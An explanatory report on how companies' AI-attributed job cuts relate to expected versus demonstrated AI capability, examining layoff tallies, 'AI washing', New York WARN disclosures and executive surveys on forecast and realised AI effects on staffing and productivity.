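# Expected and proven AI capability: what drives company decisions, and what adoption data reveal

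## What does it mean for a company to act on expected AI capability?

Companies often reorganise around a new technology before it has proved itself in their own work. Some employers have cut jobs, frozen hiring or redrawn departments because their managers believed that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon do work that people were still doing. Others made similar cuts after AI had taken over the work, and some named AI when the reason lay elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a widely reported tally of the job cuts that employers announce in the United States, sorted by the reason employers give. AI first appeared among those reasons in 2023, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025). In the first eleven months of 2026, employers named AI for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total, according to a Chinese financial news item,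 CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

How far layoff numbers are evidence that AI can do the lost jobs depends on why each company made its cuts.

### One announcement, four causes

Suppose a software company with 900 people in customer support announces that it will cut 300 of them, and its chief executive names AI as the reason. This is an *AI-attributed job cut*, meaning one that the employer attributes to AI, whether or not AI caused it. At least four different situations could have led to the announcement.

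When a company cuts jobs, AI may already be doing the work. The closest real case is Salesforce, the business-software company, which cut its support staff from 9,000 to roughly 5,000 in 2025. Its AI agents (systems that carry out a task over several steps, using other software) now handle about half of customer interactions, according to Digital Watch's *Salesforce cuts 4,000 support jobs as AI handles half of customer queries*. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, explained the cut by saying "I need less heads", as quoted in Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence by corporate standards, but Salesforce also sells these agents, so the story also serves as advertising for them.

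A company may also cut jobs because its managers expect AI to do the work soon. Uber cut 10% of its customer service jobs in July 2026, and a spokesperson argued that the company could not scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes, according to CX Today's *Uber Cuts 10% of Customer Service Team as AI Reshapes CX Operations*. By that reasoning, Uber has to fix its processes before AI can do much. CX Today found no proof of one-for-one replacement. Uber also told the team's remote workers to move to a hub office, which is hard to connect with AI, and The Next Web (2026) relayed a warning that "AI efficiency" can be a convenient label for ordinary cost-cutting. Outsiders cannot tell from Uber's statements how much each motive mattered.

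The savings from the 300 salaries may also pay for AI. A company might cut staff in one product area to fund another where it plans to use AI more heavily. Zhao, an analyst who described this pattern to CFO Brew in November 2026, thought it explained many layoffs at the time and said it had nothing to do with whether software could do the workers' jobs.

Finally, a company may use AI as a cover when it is really cutting the 300 jobs because sales are weak, because it hired too many people in 2021, or because it is moving the work to a cheaper country. In a January 2026 report covered by Fortune (2026), the research firm Oxford Economics suspected some firms of this, since blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to poor demand or past overhiring. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also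 said that some companies blame unrelated layoffs on AI, even though he has an obvious interest in AI looking powerful.

Real job cuts mix these causes, and one well-known case fits none of them neatly. Chegg, which sells study help to students, cut 388 jobs in October 2025, about 45% of its staff. Fortune (2025) reported that the company blamed students' use of generative AI and a fall in visitors from Google. AI was a cause of the cut because it drew customers away. This suggests that students found chatbots good enough to stop paying for Chegg, which is evidence of one kind of AI capability, but it doesn't show whether AI could do the jobs of Chegg's employees.

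### Terms for keeping the causes apart

*Demonstrated capability* is what an AI system has done, in a test or in real work, to a stated standard. *Expected capability* is what a decision-maker believes AI will be able to do by some future date. For example, the consumer-goods maker Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). A plan for 2030 has to depend partly on a forecast of what machines will be able to do by then, though AI is only one of the technologies involved.

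*Adoption* means any reported use of AI by a firm, from a single subscription to a fully automated process. A *realised effect* is a change in output, cost or staffing that the firm has already obtained from using AI. A firm can adopt AI without obtaining a realised effect. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a chatbot for customer enquiries and cut 45 customer service jobs. Calls then increased, and the bank withdrew the redundancies within weeks. The bank had adopted AI, but its planned payroll saving came from the redundancies. That saving would have become a realised effect of AI only if the bank had answered calls just as well without those 45 people. If Salesforce's account is right, it did handle customer enquiries just as well with fewer staff.

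*Anticipatory restructuring* is cutting jobs, freezing hiring or reorganising because of expected AI capability, before AI has had any actual effect. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) concludes from a survey of executives that companies were reducing headcount because of what AI might soon do. Uber's reorganisation is an example, if the spokesperson's account is accurate.

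*AI washing* is overstating the part AI plays in a product, a result or a decision such as a layoff. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", and Quartz applies it to firms that blame AI for cuts with other causes, such as overhiring in the pandemic boom or pressure on profit margins. The invented company would be AI washing if it had overhired in 2021 and its chatbot handled almost nothing. Anticipatory restructuring can look identical from outside, but the managers sincerely hold the belief they act on, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

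### Passing a test, using the system, gaining from it

Expectations about AI in late 2026 have considerable support. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, can fill out online forms, update customer records, research a topic on the web and summarize the findings, and install and test software largely by itself. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% with a simulated running time of roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Updating customer records is a large part of support staff's daily work, so a manager who expects agents to take over much of a support department is extrapolating from existing capabilities. A firm where AI has not yet done so may have tried an older model or none at all.

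Still, a test score doesn't show whether a particular firm can use the system. The agent needs access to the firm's records and permission to change them. Its instructions have to cover the unusual cases that experienced staff handle from memory, and someone has to answer for its mistakes. Peter Cappelli, who studies employment at the Wharton School, told CFO Brew that people who predict mass job losses know what the tool "could conceivably do, but they have no idea what work looks like". He focuses on what is practical, including what is cost-effective.

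The same capability can produce a gain in one firm and a loss in another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a support worker takes 10 minutes per enquiry, or 1,000 minutes for 100 enquiries. An agent answers 70 of the 100 correctly but does not indicate which 30 are wrong, so someone must check all 100 answers and redo 30. If each check takes 3 minutes, the firm spends 300 minutes checking and 300 redoing, which saves 40% of the labour before paying for the agent. If each check takes 8 minutes, because the worker has to read the customer's whole history, the total is 1,100 minutes and the firm is worse off than before. The firm breaks even on labour at 7 minutes per check. A benchmark score does not show how long checks will take, and a manager may not know either until the system has been running for some time. An agent that got 95 answers right, or that reliably flagged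 its doubtful ones, would change the result for both firms.

Even firms that use AI well may have to wait for the gains to appear in their accounts. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and in March Fortune (2026) applied his remark to a study of chief financial officers. John Graham, a finance professor involved in the study, said the productivity gains executives report were closer to a wish than a realised fact, with little showing up yet in revenue. He was describing company results in early 2026, which do not show the limits of what the models could do then, and show even less about what they can do now.

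### From capability to statistic

A number in a monthly report is several steps removed from what AI can do. AI's capability shapes a manager's belief, the manager makes a decision based partly on that belief, the company announces the decision, and somebody counts the announcement. Each step can make the number a less accurate measure of AI's capability.

Companies can overestimate what AI can do, as Commonwealth Bank did, when managers see a good demonstration and assume that AI can do the whole job. Someone who last tried an agent a year ago will expect too little, because their idea of what agents can do is out of date.

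A company's decisions depend on more than what it believes AI can do. CX Today's *Atlassian Follows Salesforce's Lead, Slashes Customer Support Roles* notes that ServiceNow decided not to cut support staff while its competitors Salesforce and the software company Atlassian were doing so. Salesforce and ServiceNow differed in whether they chose to take the benefit of AI as a smaller payroll, not in whether AI worked for them. In an assessment published in February, Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, judged that the state of the economy had also influenced most recent cuts in customer service, and that automation alone did not explain them (Gartner, 2026).

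A company's motives appear most plainly in its announcements, and outsiders learn much about them from its *earnings call*, a conference call, usually quarterly, on which the executives of a listed company present its results and answer questions from financial analysts. Investors buy and sell shares based on what executives say, and regulators may investigate false statements. In comments that Bracewell (2026) republished, David Shargel, a lawyer at the firm, warned that companies face "serious repercussions" if regulators think they have misled shareholders about AI and layoffs. So executives can be quite exact on these calls. Procter & Gamble's finance chief, Andre Schulten, told investors in April 2026 that the company's supply-chain programme used only some AI and that the rest was more basic automation, as Supply Chain Dive reported. By December, CFi.CN was listing the company's planned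 cuts alongside AI layoffs at technology firms without mentioning that detail.

Investors also give executives a reason to talk up AI. Cappelli calls such talk "the kind of thing investors want to hear". An expert told Built In, a technology careers site, that AI serves in earnings reports as "a safe thing to hide behind", as tariffs and the pandemic did before it (*Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*).

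Employees and the public give companies a reason to play down AI's role, and this pressure grew during 2026. Axios traced the change from 2024, when the payments company Klarna boasted that its assistant did the work of 700 agents, to August 2026, when Etsy's chief executive insisted that AI had not driven 220 job cuts but said it was changing the skills the company needed. An Etsy spokesperson said the company had chosen that framing deliberately. Microsoft and Patreon used similar wording. *HubSpot Axes 660 Jobs as AI Reshapes Company* (Puri, 2026) reports that the software company cut nearly 660 jobs in October in a reorganisation around AI, and that its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, denied that efficiencies from AI were the reason. Two years earlier, the company might well have credited AI for the same cut. Companies can therefore understate AI's role as well as exaggerate it through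 AI washing, and nobody outside knows which is more common at a given moment.

Figures on job cuts can combine very different cases. CME Group, the exchange operator, explains in its notes on the Challenger figures that an "announced job cut" can mean closing a vacancy or withdrawing a hiring plan, without anyone losing a job, and that the cut may happen at once, years later or never. TechTarget (2026) reports that one tracking site lists over 97,000 of more than 127,000 technology layoffs in 2026 under AI, a category that includes firms replacing people with AI, firms raising money for AI and firms losing business to it. A survey by Gartner (2026) gives a single figure for customer service leaders who have made AI-driven layoffs and those who are only planning them.

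The Challenger count of job cuts attributed to AI fell sharply from August to October 2026, although AI did not become less capable in those months. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May alone, according to CME Group (2026), and nearly 113,000 by the end of July, according to Axios. The eleven-month total implies only about 8,500 for the next three months combined, even though GPT-6 Astra came out in the middle of that period. The count rebounded to 20,992 in November. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done", so at least part of the rebound concerned expected capability.

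An observer cannot infer AI capability from the statistic alone, because very different situations can produce the same entry. "300 jobs, reason: AI" could mean that agents are closing a third of the company's enquiries, that managers think agents will do so by next year, that the company has a large computing bill to pay, or that sales are down. Missing entries also mislead. ServiceNow never appears, however good its agents are, and a company that has learned to deny AI's role may be listed under "restructuring". To judge capability, the observer needs more direct evidence, such as the share of enquiries that agents close without human help and what happens to call volumes after the staff have gone. At Commonwealth Bank, call volumes provided that evidence within weeks.

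## What reasons do companies give for AI-related job cuts?

Companies cite AI as a reason for job cuts far more often to some audiences than to others. In a survey at the end of 2025, about 60% of senior executives said their organisations had already cut staff in anticipation of AI. US employers publicly attributed only 5% of the job cuts they announced that year to AI. New York State requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff and to state in it whether automation played a part, and none of the first 160 or so companies to file said that it had.

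### What executives told a survey

The 60% comes from the survey behind Davenport and Srinivasan's article. The Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm the two founded, questioned 1,006 executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use.

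Later accounts misreported these figures. The Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), says "nearly 90%" of organisations have "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, gives "almost 60%" for what seems to be the same measure. The two groups that cut staff add up to 60%, and including the firms that slowed hiring brings the total to 89%. Apparently, the press release combines staff cuts with hiring freezes, and Bacudo applies the figure for staff cuts to hiring. The "thirty times" in the release's title also works only as 60 divided by 2.

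That ratio is too high because the 60% includes cuts of every size, while the 2% includes only large ones. For large cuts alone, 21% of organisations made them in anticipation of AI and 2% after implementing it, a ratio of roughly ten to one. The press release gives no figure for small cuts after implementation. The four published answers add up to 91%, so if each executive could choose only one, at most 9% of organisations made such cuts, and that 9% also includes every organisation that changed nothing. Even if all 9% made small cuts after implementation, cuts in anticipation would still be more than five times as common as cuts after implementation. But if the questionnaire offered no answer for small cuts after implementation, some executives may have picked "low to moderate" as the nearest fit, and the 39% would be too high.

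These executives also counted older technology as AI. Half named analytical AI as their most valuable type and 40% named rule-based automation, both of which are decades old. Only 9% named generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Some of the "implementation" behind the 2% may therefore have involved no recent model. Large cuts after implementation were rare even though 90% of organisations reported getting value from AI.

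The institute has a commercial interest in some of these results. It sells advice on getting returns from AI and is the research partner of Scaled Agile, which issued the press release. Scaled Agile sells training and methods for reorganising firms. The release's main message, that organisations do better when they measure AI's value and train their people, closely matches what the two businesses sell. The finding on anticipatory cuts helps them less directly, though portraying executives as rushing ahead without measuring anything could still help a business that advises on measurement.

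A differently worded question produces a much smaller number. In the survey that McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) describes, 14% of respondents reported that AI had actually reduced headcount over the previous year. The samples differ too, but the phrase "in anticipation of AI" is broad. It covers both a manager who has watched a pilot project succeed for six months and one who has only seen a sales presentation, and an executive who cut staff for three reasons can truthfully say that AI was one of them. The Work Forward also mentions that two-thirds of chief executives told the Wall Street Journal in December that they were freezing hiring because of uncertainty about the economy and AI, an answer that doesn't separate the two causes. The survey that used the phrase "in anticipation of AI" is good evidence that expectations about AI were common in staffing decisions,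 but much weaker evidence of how many jobs would have survived without them.

### How Challenger counts public explanations

According to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025), Challenger, Gray & Christmas uses companies' public statements and government filings to sort announced job cuts by the reason the employer gives. It doesn't investigate whether the reason is true.

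Each job cut seems to be counted under a single reason. The reasons that the Ohio Society of CPAs lists for the first half of 2025, from bankruptcies to federal cost-cutting, add up to about 730,000 of the 744,308 cuts announced, which leaves little room for double counting. Someone therefore has to choose one reason for a plan with several causes, and cuts at a company that mentions both AI and weak demand could be counted under either.

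The monthly figures for 2026 are below. The figures for January, July and August–September are differences between running totals reported by Blumenfeld and the trade publication Human Resources Director.

| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
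| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August–September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Employers have cited AI for 214,218 job cuts since 2023, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Two-thirds of those came in the first eleven months of 2026.

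AI's share of all job cuts has risen faster than the number of cuts attributed to AI. That number grew 2.6 times in a year, from 54,694 through November 2025 to 142,393, while the share more than quadrupled. Much of the difference arises because unusually large federal government cuts raised the 2025 total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Had total cuts stayed at their 2025 level, the 142,393 AI cuts would have made up about 12% of them instead of 21%.

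A few large announcements can also dominate a month. Procter & Gamble, based in Cincinnati, Ohio, named AI among the reasons for its plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030. In November, Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and consumer-products companies nationwide announced 16,807, their highest monthly total since at least 2012 (Blumenfeld reports both figures). Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of both numbers, and perhaps for most of the month's AI count. If so, the largest AI total since May comes mainly from a target several years away, in a programme that the company's finance chief had described as using some AI alongside more basic automation.

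Even so, AI-attributed cuts did spread beyond technology companies in November. Technology firms announced 6,949 cuts that month, so at least 14,000 of the AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate, a large American insurer, cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

The AI category doesn't separate companies that have replaced workers with AI from companies that cut jobs to free up money. Commenting on the March figures, Andy Challenger said that technology firms were replacing some roles because AI could do coding work, while other industries were still "testing the limits" of the technology. Challenger said of the April figures that even where AI wasn't taking over a job, the budget for that job was going to AI (CBS News, 2026).

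Other analysts use different categories, which don't always make the reasons clearer. Gartner placed 17% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 under "repositioning", and 7% in the second half. A company might reposition itself to sell AI, to pay for it, or to leave a declining market unrelated to AI, so it is hard to read the fall as a trend in any one of these reasons.

### Why companies name AI, or avoid it

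Until the middle of 2025, American employers rarely cited AI as a reason for job cuts. Challenger recorded 75 AI-attributed cuts in the first six months of that year and nearly 54,800 in the next six. In the first half, employers also attributed some 20,000 cuts to other technological causes, mostly under the heading "technological update". Andy Challenger suspected at the time that AI was behind some of these, and said that companies may avoid the connection because they "don't want press on it". AI systems improved during 2025, but not enough to explain the full increase in AI-attributed cuts. Much of it must have come from a few large employers and from a change in what companies were willing to say.

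By early 2026 several economists thought the incentive had reversed. According to Fortune (2026), Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, thinks that naming AI spares a company from telling investors it has struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy. Employers blamed tariffs for only 7,908 cuts in 2025. This low figure is consistent with Gimbel's view, but also with tariffs having led to few job cuts, or with companies describing the effects of tariffs as "market and economic conditions", the reason given for 245,000 cuts in the first eleven months of the year.

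In a poll of American hiring managers by Resume.org, a résumé-building website, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than admitting to financial constraints. This is unusually direct evidence of AI washing, since people rarely volunteer that they shade the truth. But hiring managers seldom write the announcements that investors read or that Challenger counts. The 59% would also include managers who had two real reasons for a cut and emphasised the more flattering one. Finally, websites that serve job seekers commission such polls partly to get press coverage, which gives them an incentive to ask striking questions.

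Peter Cappelli, a Wharton professor, told Fortune in January 2026 that behind headlines blaming AI for job cuts, companies were actually saying "We expect that AI will cover this work". He added, "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping." A company whose AI agents had already taken over the work would have good reason to tell investors, who value realised savings more than expected ones. An announcement that mentions only future effects is therefore some evidence that the company has no realised effect to report, though its forecast may still be right.

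### What companies tell New York State

New York offers a useful comparison because employers there must answer a question about automation when they report large job cuts. The state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) rules generally require large employers to give 90 days' warning of a plant closing or mass layoff. A mass layoff is one that affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff at a site. In March 2025, on the instructions of Governor Kathy Hochul, the state's labour department added a mandatory checkbox to the form. Employers use it to state whether the job losses are related to "technological innovation or automation" (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). Those that tick the box must also name the technology.

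About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) noted that the companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools.

None of the 160 companies ticked the box, which is surprising even if AI-related layoffs are fairly rare. If 5% of companies had cut jobs for a reason related to automation, and all of them answered truthfully, about eight would be expected to tick it, and the chance that none would is less than one in a thousand. This estimate is rough because the 5% comes from Challenger's national figure for 2025, which is a share of jobs, not companies. If the true rate was 1%, the chance that no company would tick the box is about one in five. Either AI was behind very few of these layoffs, or companies that could have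 ticked the box chose not to.

A company that cites AI to impress investors has no reason to do so in a legal notice, which isn't written for them. Ticking the box on the notice also carries some risk, because the company has to identify a particular technology in a document that regulators, journalists and former employees can read. A lawyer reviewing the notice would probably advise against volunteering anything doubtful. Companies therefore have a reason to understate AI's role in these notices, whereas press releases tended to exaggerate it for much of this period. The truth probably lies between the two, but the gap is wide and neither source helps much to narrow it.

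The question on the form also fits some causes badly. A cautious bank that cuts 300 jobs because it expects AI to do the work next year could say the losses are not "related to" automation, since no machine has taken over the work yet. An employer that lays people off to pay for AI could justify leaving the box empty even more easily. So the zero is stronger evidence against a wave of completed replacement at New York sites than against job cuts made in anticipation of AI. It is no evidence about hiring freezes, which require no notice. In the Return on AI Institute's survey, 29% of organisations had responded with hiring freezes.

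Lawmakers have started to seek more disclosure. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counts three states with rules on disclosing AI's part in layoffs. California joined them on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring additional disclosures if AI or another automated technology causes a mass layoff, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains. "Causes" is a stricter test than "related to", so it may produce even fewer admissions. A New York bill would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices, even if they have not laid anyone off. In August, its sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Regular reports could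 capture hiring freezes and slow attrition, if employers are more forthcoming in them than they have been with the checkbox.

### Comparing the reasons with results

Researchers can avoid having to judge companies' motives by checking whether those that cut staff benefit more from AI. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reported that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce and that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns on investment.

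If most of these companies had cut jobs because AI was already doing the work, we would expect them to have better returns than companies that cut nobody. The lack of a link between cuts and returns fits better with cuts based on expectations, budgets or ordinary business trouble, but it is far from decisive. A company that uses AI well may keep its people and sell more, which raises returns among the firms that didn't cut. Companies that cut jobs also pay for severance and software before they see the savings. If 80% of 350 companies made reductions, only about 70 are left to compare them with, so the survey could easily miss a modest difference.

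Job cuts and financial returns are only indirect evidence of how well AI does the work. A company's stated reason for cutting jobs is most useful when it includes something outsiders can check. For example, Salesforce says that AI agents handle about half of its customer interactions, and false claims of that kind tend to lead to complaints, longer waiting times or quiet rehiring. Procter & Gamble's target doesn't yet offer anything comparable, so the plants it has already automated are better evidence of what AI can do in its supply chain than the number of jobs it expects to lose by 2030.

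## How well have executives predicted AI's effects on their own firms?

In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. When McKinsey asked again in May and June 2026, 14% reported that it had done so, less than half the share that had expected it. Yet the share expecting AI to shrink their workforce in the year ahead rose to 39%.

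### Forecasts of job cuts, a year later

Most of the people who answered in 2026 had not made the forecast in 2025. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 1,753 respondents in 2025 and follow-up answers from 1,521 in 2026, all at organisations that use AI. Only 552 people completed both surveys. McKinsey analysed those 552 separately and found the same pattern, but the report gives no figures for them.

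We therefore can't tell from the two percentages whether the firms that cut staff were the ones that had expected to. If both samples represent the same population of firms, at most 44% of the expected reductions happened (14 of every 32). The share is lower if some of the firms that cut staff had not expected to. A table of what each of the 552 respondents forecast and then reported would settle the question.

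Two other weaknesses in the comparison are too small to explain the gap. The second survey took place several weeks before the forecast year ended, so it missed some late cuts. Respondents also came from all levels of their organisations, and a middle manager may not know why the company left a vacancy unfilled. In 2026, 13% said they didn't know how AI had affected headcount. Even if all of them worked at firms that had shrunk because of AI, the total would be 27%, still below 32%.

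Respondents also overestimated growth. In 2025, 13% expected AI to increase their organisation's headcount, and a year later 8% reported an increase. They overestimated deep cuts by about as much as shallow ones. In 2025, 12% expected AI to reduce the workforce by more than a tenth, and about 6% later reported a reduction of that size. Respondents seem to have expected too much change of every kind, which looks more like a mistake about speed than particular pessimism about jobs.

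Every August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey how AI has changed their workforce. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports that 13% of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI within six months, about the same share as in 2024. Only 1% had done so in the previous six months. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) gives the next year's results.

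| Service firms using AI | Expected in August 2025, for the next six months | Reported in August 2026, for the past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers because of AI | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | nearly half | just over a third |

The periods in the two columns don't overlap. The forecast covered August 2025 to February 2026, and the reports cover the six months after that, so a burst of layoffs in the autumn would appear in neither survey. For the layoff forecasts to have been right, such a burst would have had to happen twice, in the winter of 2024–25 and again a year later. That is unlikely but possible, because the share of firms reporting layoffs fluctuates. In August 2024, it was 10% among service firms using AI. The group of AI users also changed, growing from 40% of service firms to 61%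 between the last two surveys.

The firms predicted extra hiring well but layoffs badly. This may be because a firm can hire an AI specialist whenever it likes, but can lay off workers successfully only if the AI system can do their work. Manufacturers, however, expected no AI layoffs in 2025 and reported none in 2026.

These results don't show that AI was incapable of the work, and both follow-up surveys finished before GPT-6 Astra came out. If the 39% forecast is too high by the same proportion as the 32% forecast was, about 17% of respondents will report a reduction in mid-2027, but the newer forecast covers a year when much stronger models will be available.

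### Forecasts for the next three years

The largest set of forecasts comes from central banks and universities that already survey executives regularly about sales and staffing. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% reported no effect of AI on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee, the study's measure of productivity.

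For the next three years, however, the same executives forecast on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. British executives forecast the largest fall in employment, 1.4%, ten times the 0.14% they attributed to AI over the previous three years. Less than a year earlier, in early 2025, they had forecast a fall of 0.8%.

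Most firms (63%) forecast no effect on employment, while 18% forecast a fall of less than 5% and 8% a fall of more than 5%. To calculate the average forecast, Yotzov and colleagues counted each small fall as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%. The 8% of firms that expected large falls therefore account for more than half of the expected losses (8 × 7.5 = 60, against 18 × 2.5 = 45), and their share depends on the assumed 7.5%. If those firms typically expected a fall of 15%, the true average forecast is a much larger fall than 0.7%.

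Little of the expected reduction would come from layoffs. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms forecasting cuts how they would make them, and the firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. These firms are a small part of one country's sample, but their answers fit the New York results, where slower hiring was far more common than layoffs. A tally of announced job cuts could therefore miss most of the effect even if the forecast is correct.

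These results contrast with the Return on AI Institute's survey from about the same time, in which 60% of executives said their organisations had cut staff in anticipation of AI. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked how the *adoption* of AI had affected the number of employees, and an executive who cut jobs before adopting any AI could truthfully answer that it had had no effect. The central banks also recruit executives by telephone and check who they are, and their panels cover the whole economy, including many firms with little reason to think about AI, so their figures are probably the better guide to the typical firm.

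In December 2025, about 3,000 American workers answered the same questions as executives about their own employers. On average, the workers expected AI to raise employment by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected it to reduce employment by 1.2%. Workers also expected a smaller productivity gain, 0.9% compared with the executives' 2.3%. It is not yet known which group is right. Executives know more about staffing plans, and they can make their own forecast come true by leaving vacancies unfilled. Workers may know more about how much AI helps with a given task, though both groups reported using it for similar amounts of time, under two hours a week.

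Yotzov and colleagues trust the executives partly because their panels have a good record of forecasting sales and employment. Firms that expected to grow faster generally did so over the following year. However, the slope of the relationship between expected and actual growth is only about one half. If one firm expected its workforce to grow 10 percentage points faster than another's, it grew about 5 points faster on average. This slope describes differences between firms and is weak evidence of whether the average forecast is too high, so it doesn't justify simply halving the 0.7%.

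AI's effects are also harder to forecast than sales, which executives can estimate from orders and last year's budget. The forecasts are harder to check too, because in 2028 an executive will have to judge how many people the firm would have employed without AI, which payroll records don't show. The past three years, which showed little change, don't help much either, since for most of that time firms were using far weaker models than they can buy now.

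### The gains executives perceive and the gains their answers imply

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives around the end of 2025, most of them through the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. When weighted to represent the whole economy, the executives' answers imply that AI will remove 501,836 American jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the total. About three-quarters of the losses are in finance and in services that employ many graduates. Half the executives wrote that AI would replace no roles at their firm.

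The survey asked how AI had changed output per worker, and separately how it had changed revenue and employment. The last two answers are enough to work out a productivity figure:

*implied productivity growth = AI-attributed revenue growth − AI-attributed employment growth*

The percentage change in revenue per worker is roughly the percentage change in revenue minus the percentage change in employment. For 2026, large firms (at least 500 employees) expected AI to raise revenue by 1.83% and reduce employment by 0.70%, which implies a gain of about 2.53% in revenue per worker. The table shows the same calculation for small firms and for 2025.

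| | Revenue | Employment | Implied productivity gain | Perceived productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms, 2025 | +1.04% | −0.01% | 1.05% | 2.10% |
| Large firms, 2026 (expected) | +1.83% | −0.70% | 2.53% | 3.06% |
| Small firms, 2025 | +0.54% | −0.01% | 0.55% | 1.67% |
| Small firms, 2026 (expected) | +1.82% | +0.08% | 1.74% | 2.97% |

Baslandze and colleagues' own implied figures for 2026 are slightly lower, at 2.41% for large firms and 1.62% for small ones, presumably because some executives answered only one of the two questions.

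In every row, executives perceived a bigger gain than their other answers imply. Across all firms, the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026) reports an average perceived gain of 1.8% and an implied gain of 0.6% for 2025. For 2026 the figures are 3.0% and 1.8%, so the gap is 1.2 percentage points in both years. The gap between the medians is wider for 2026, when the median executive expected AI to raise output per worker by 3% and the median implied gain was zero.

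Rounding in the questionnaire could plausibly account for part of the 1.2-point gap, though probably not all of it. Executives chose from bands, such as "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)", and Baslandze and colleagues counted that band as 3% and "little to no change" as zero. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.8% and reduced its staff by 0.8%, the executive would report little or no change on both questions, for an implied gain of zero. But output per worker would have risen by about 1.6%, which falls in the next band and counts as 3%. The researchers still found the gap when they used the lower and upper ends of the bands, but that check seems to leave the smallest changes at zero.

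### Over-optimism or late revenue

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay. Staff save time on individual tasks, but the firm is still experimenting and training people, and the revenue comes later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. As evidence, they note that the gain executives perceived for 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026 in each of the four sectors they studied.

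That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. An executive convinced that AI made staff more productive this year will naturally expect revenue to follow next year. The match shows that finance chiefs believe revenue gains lag productivity gains, and they could be wrong. The paper lists optimism among the limits of survey data, and in March one of its authors, John Graham, openly doubted the reported gains.

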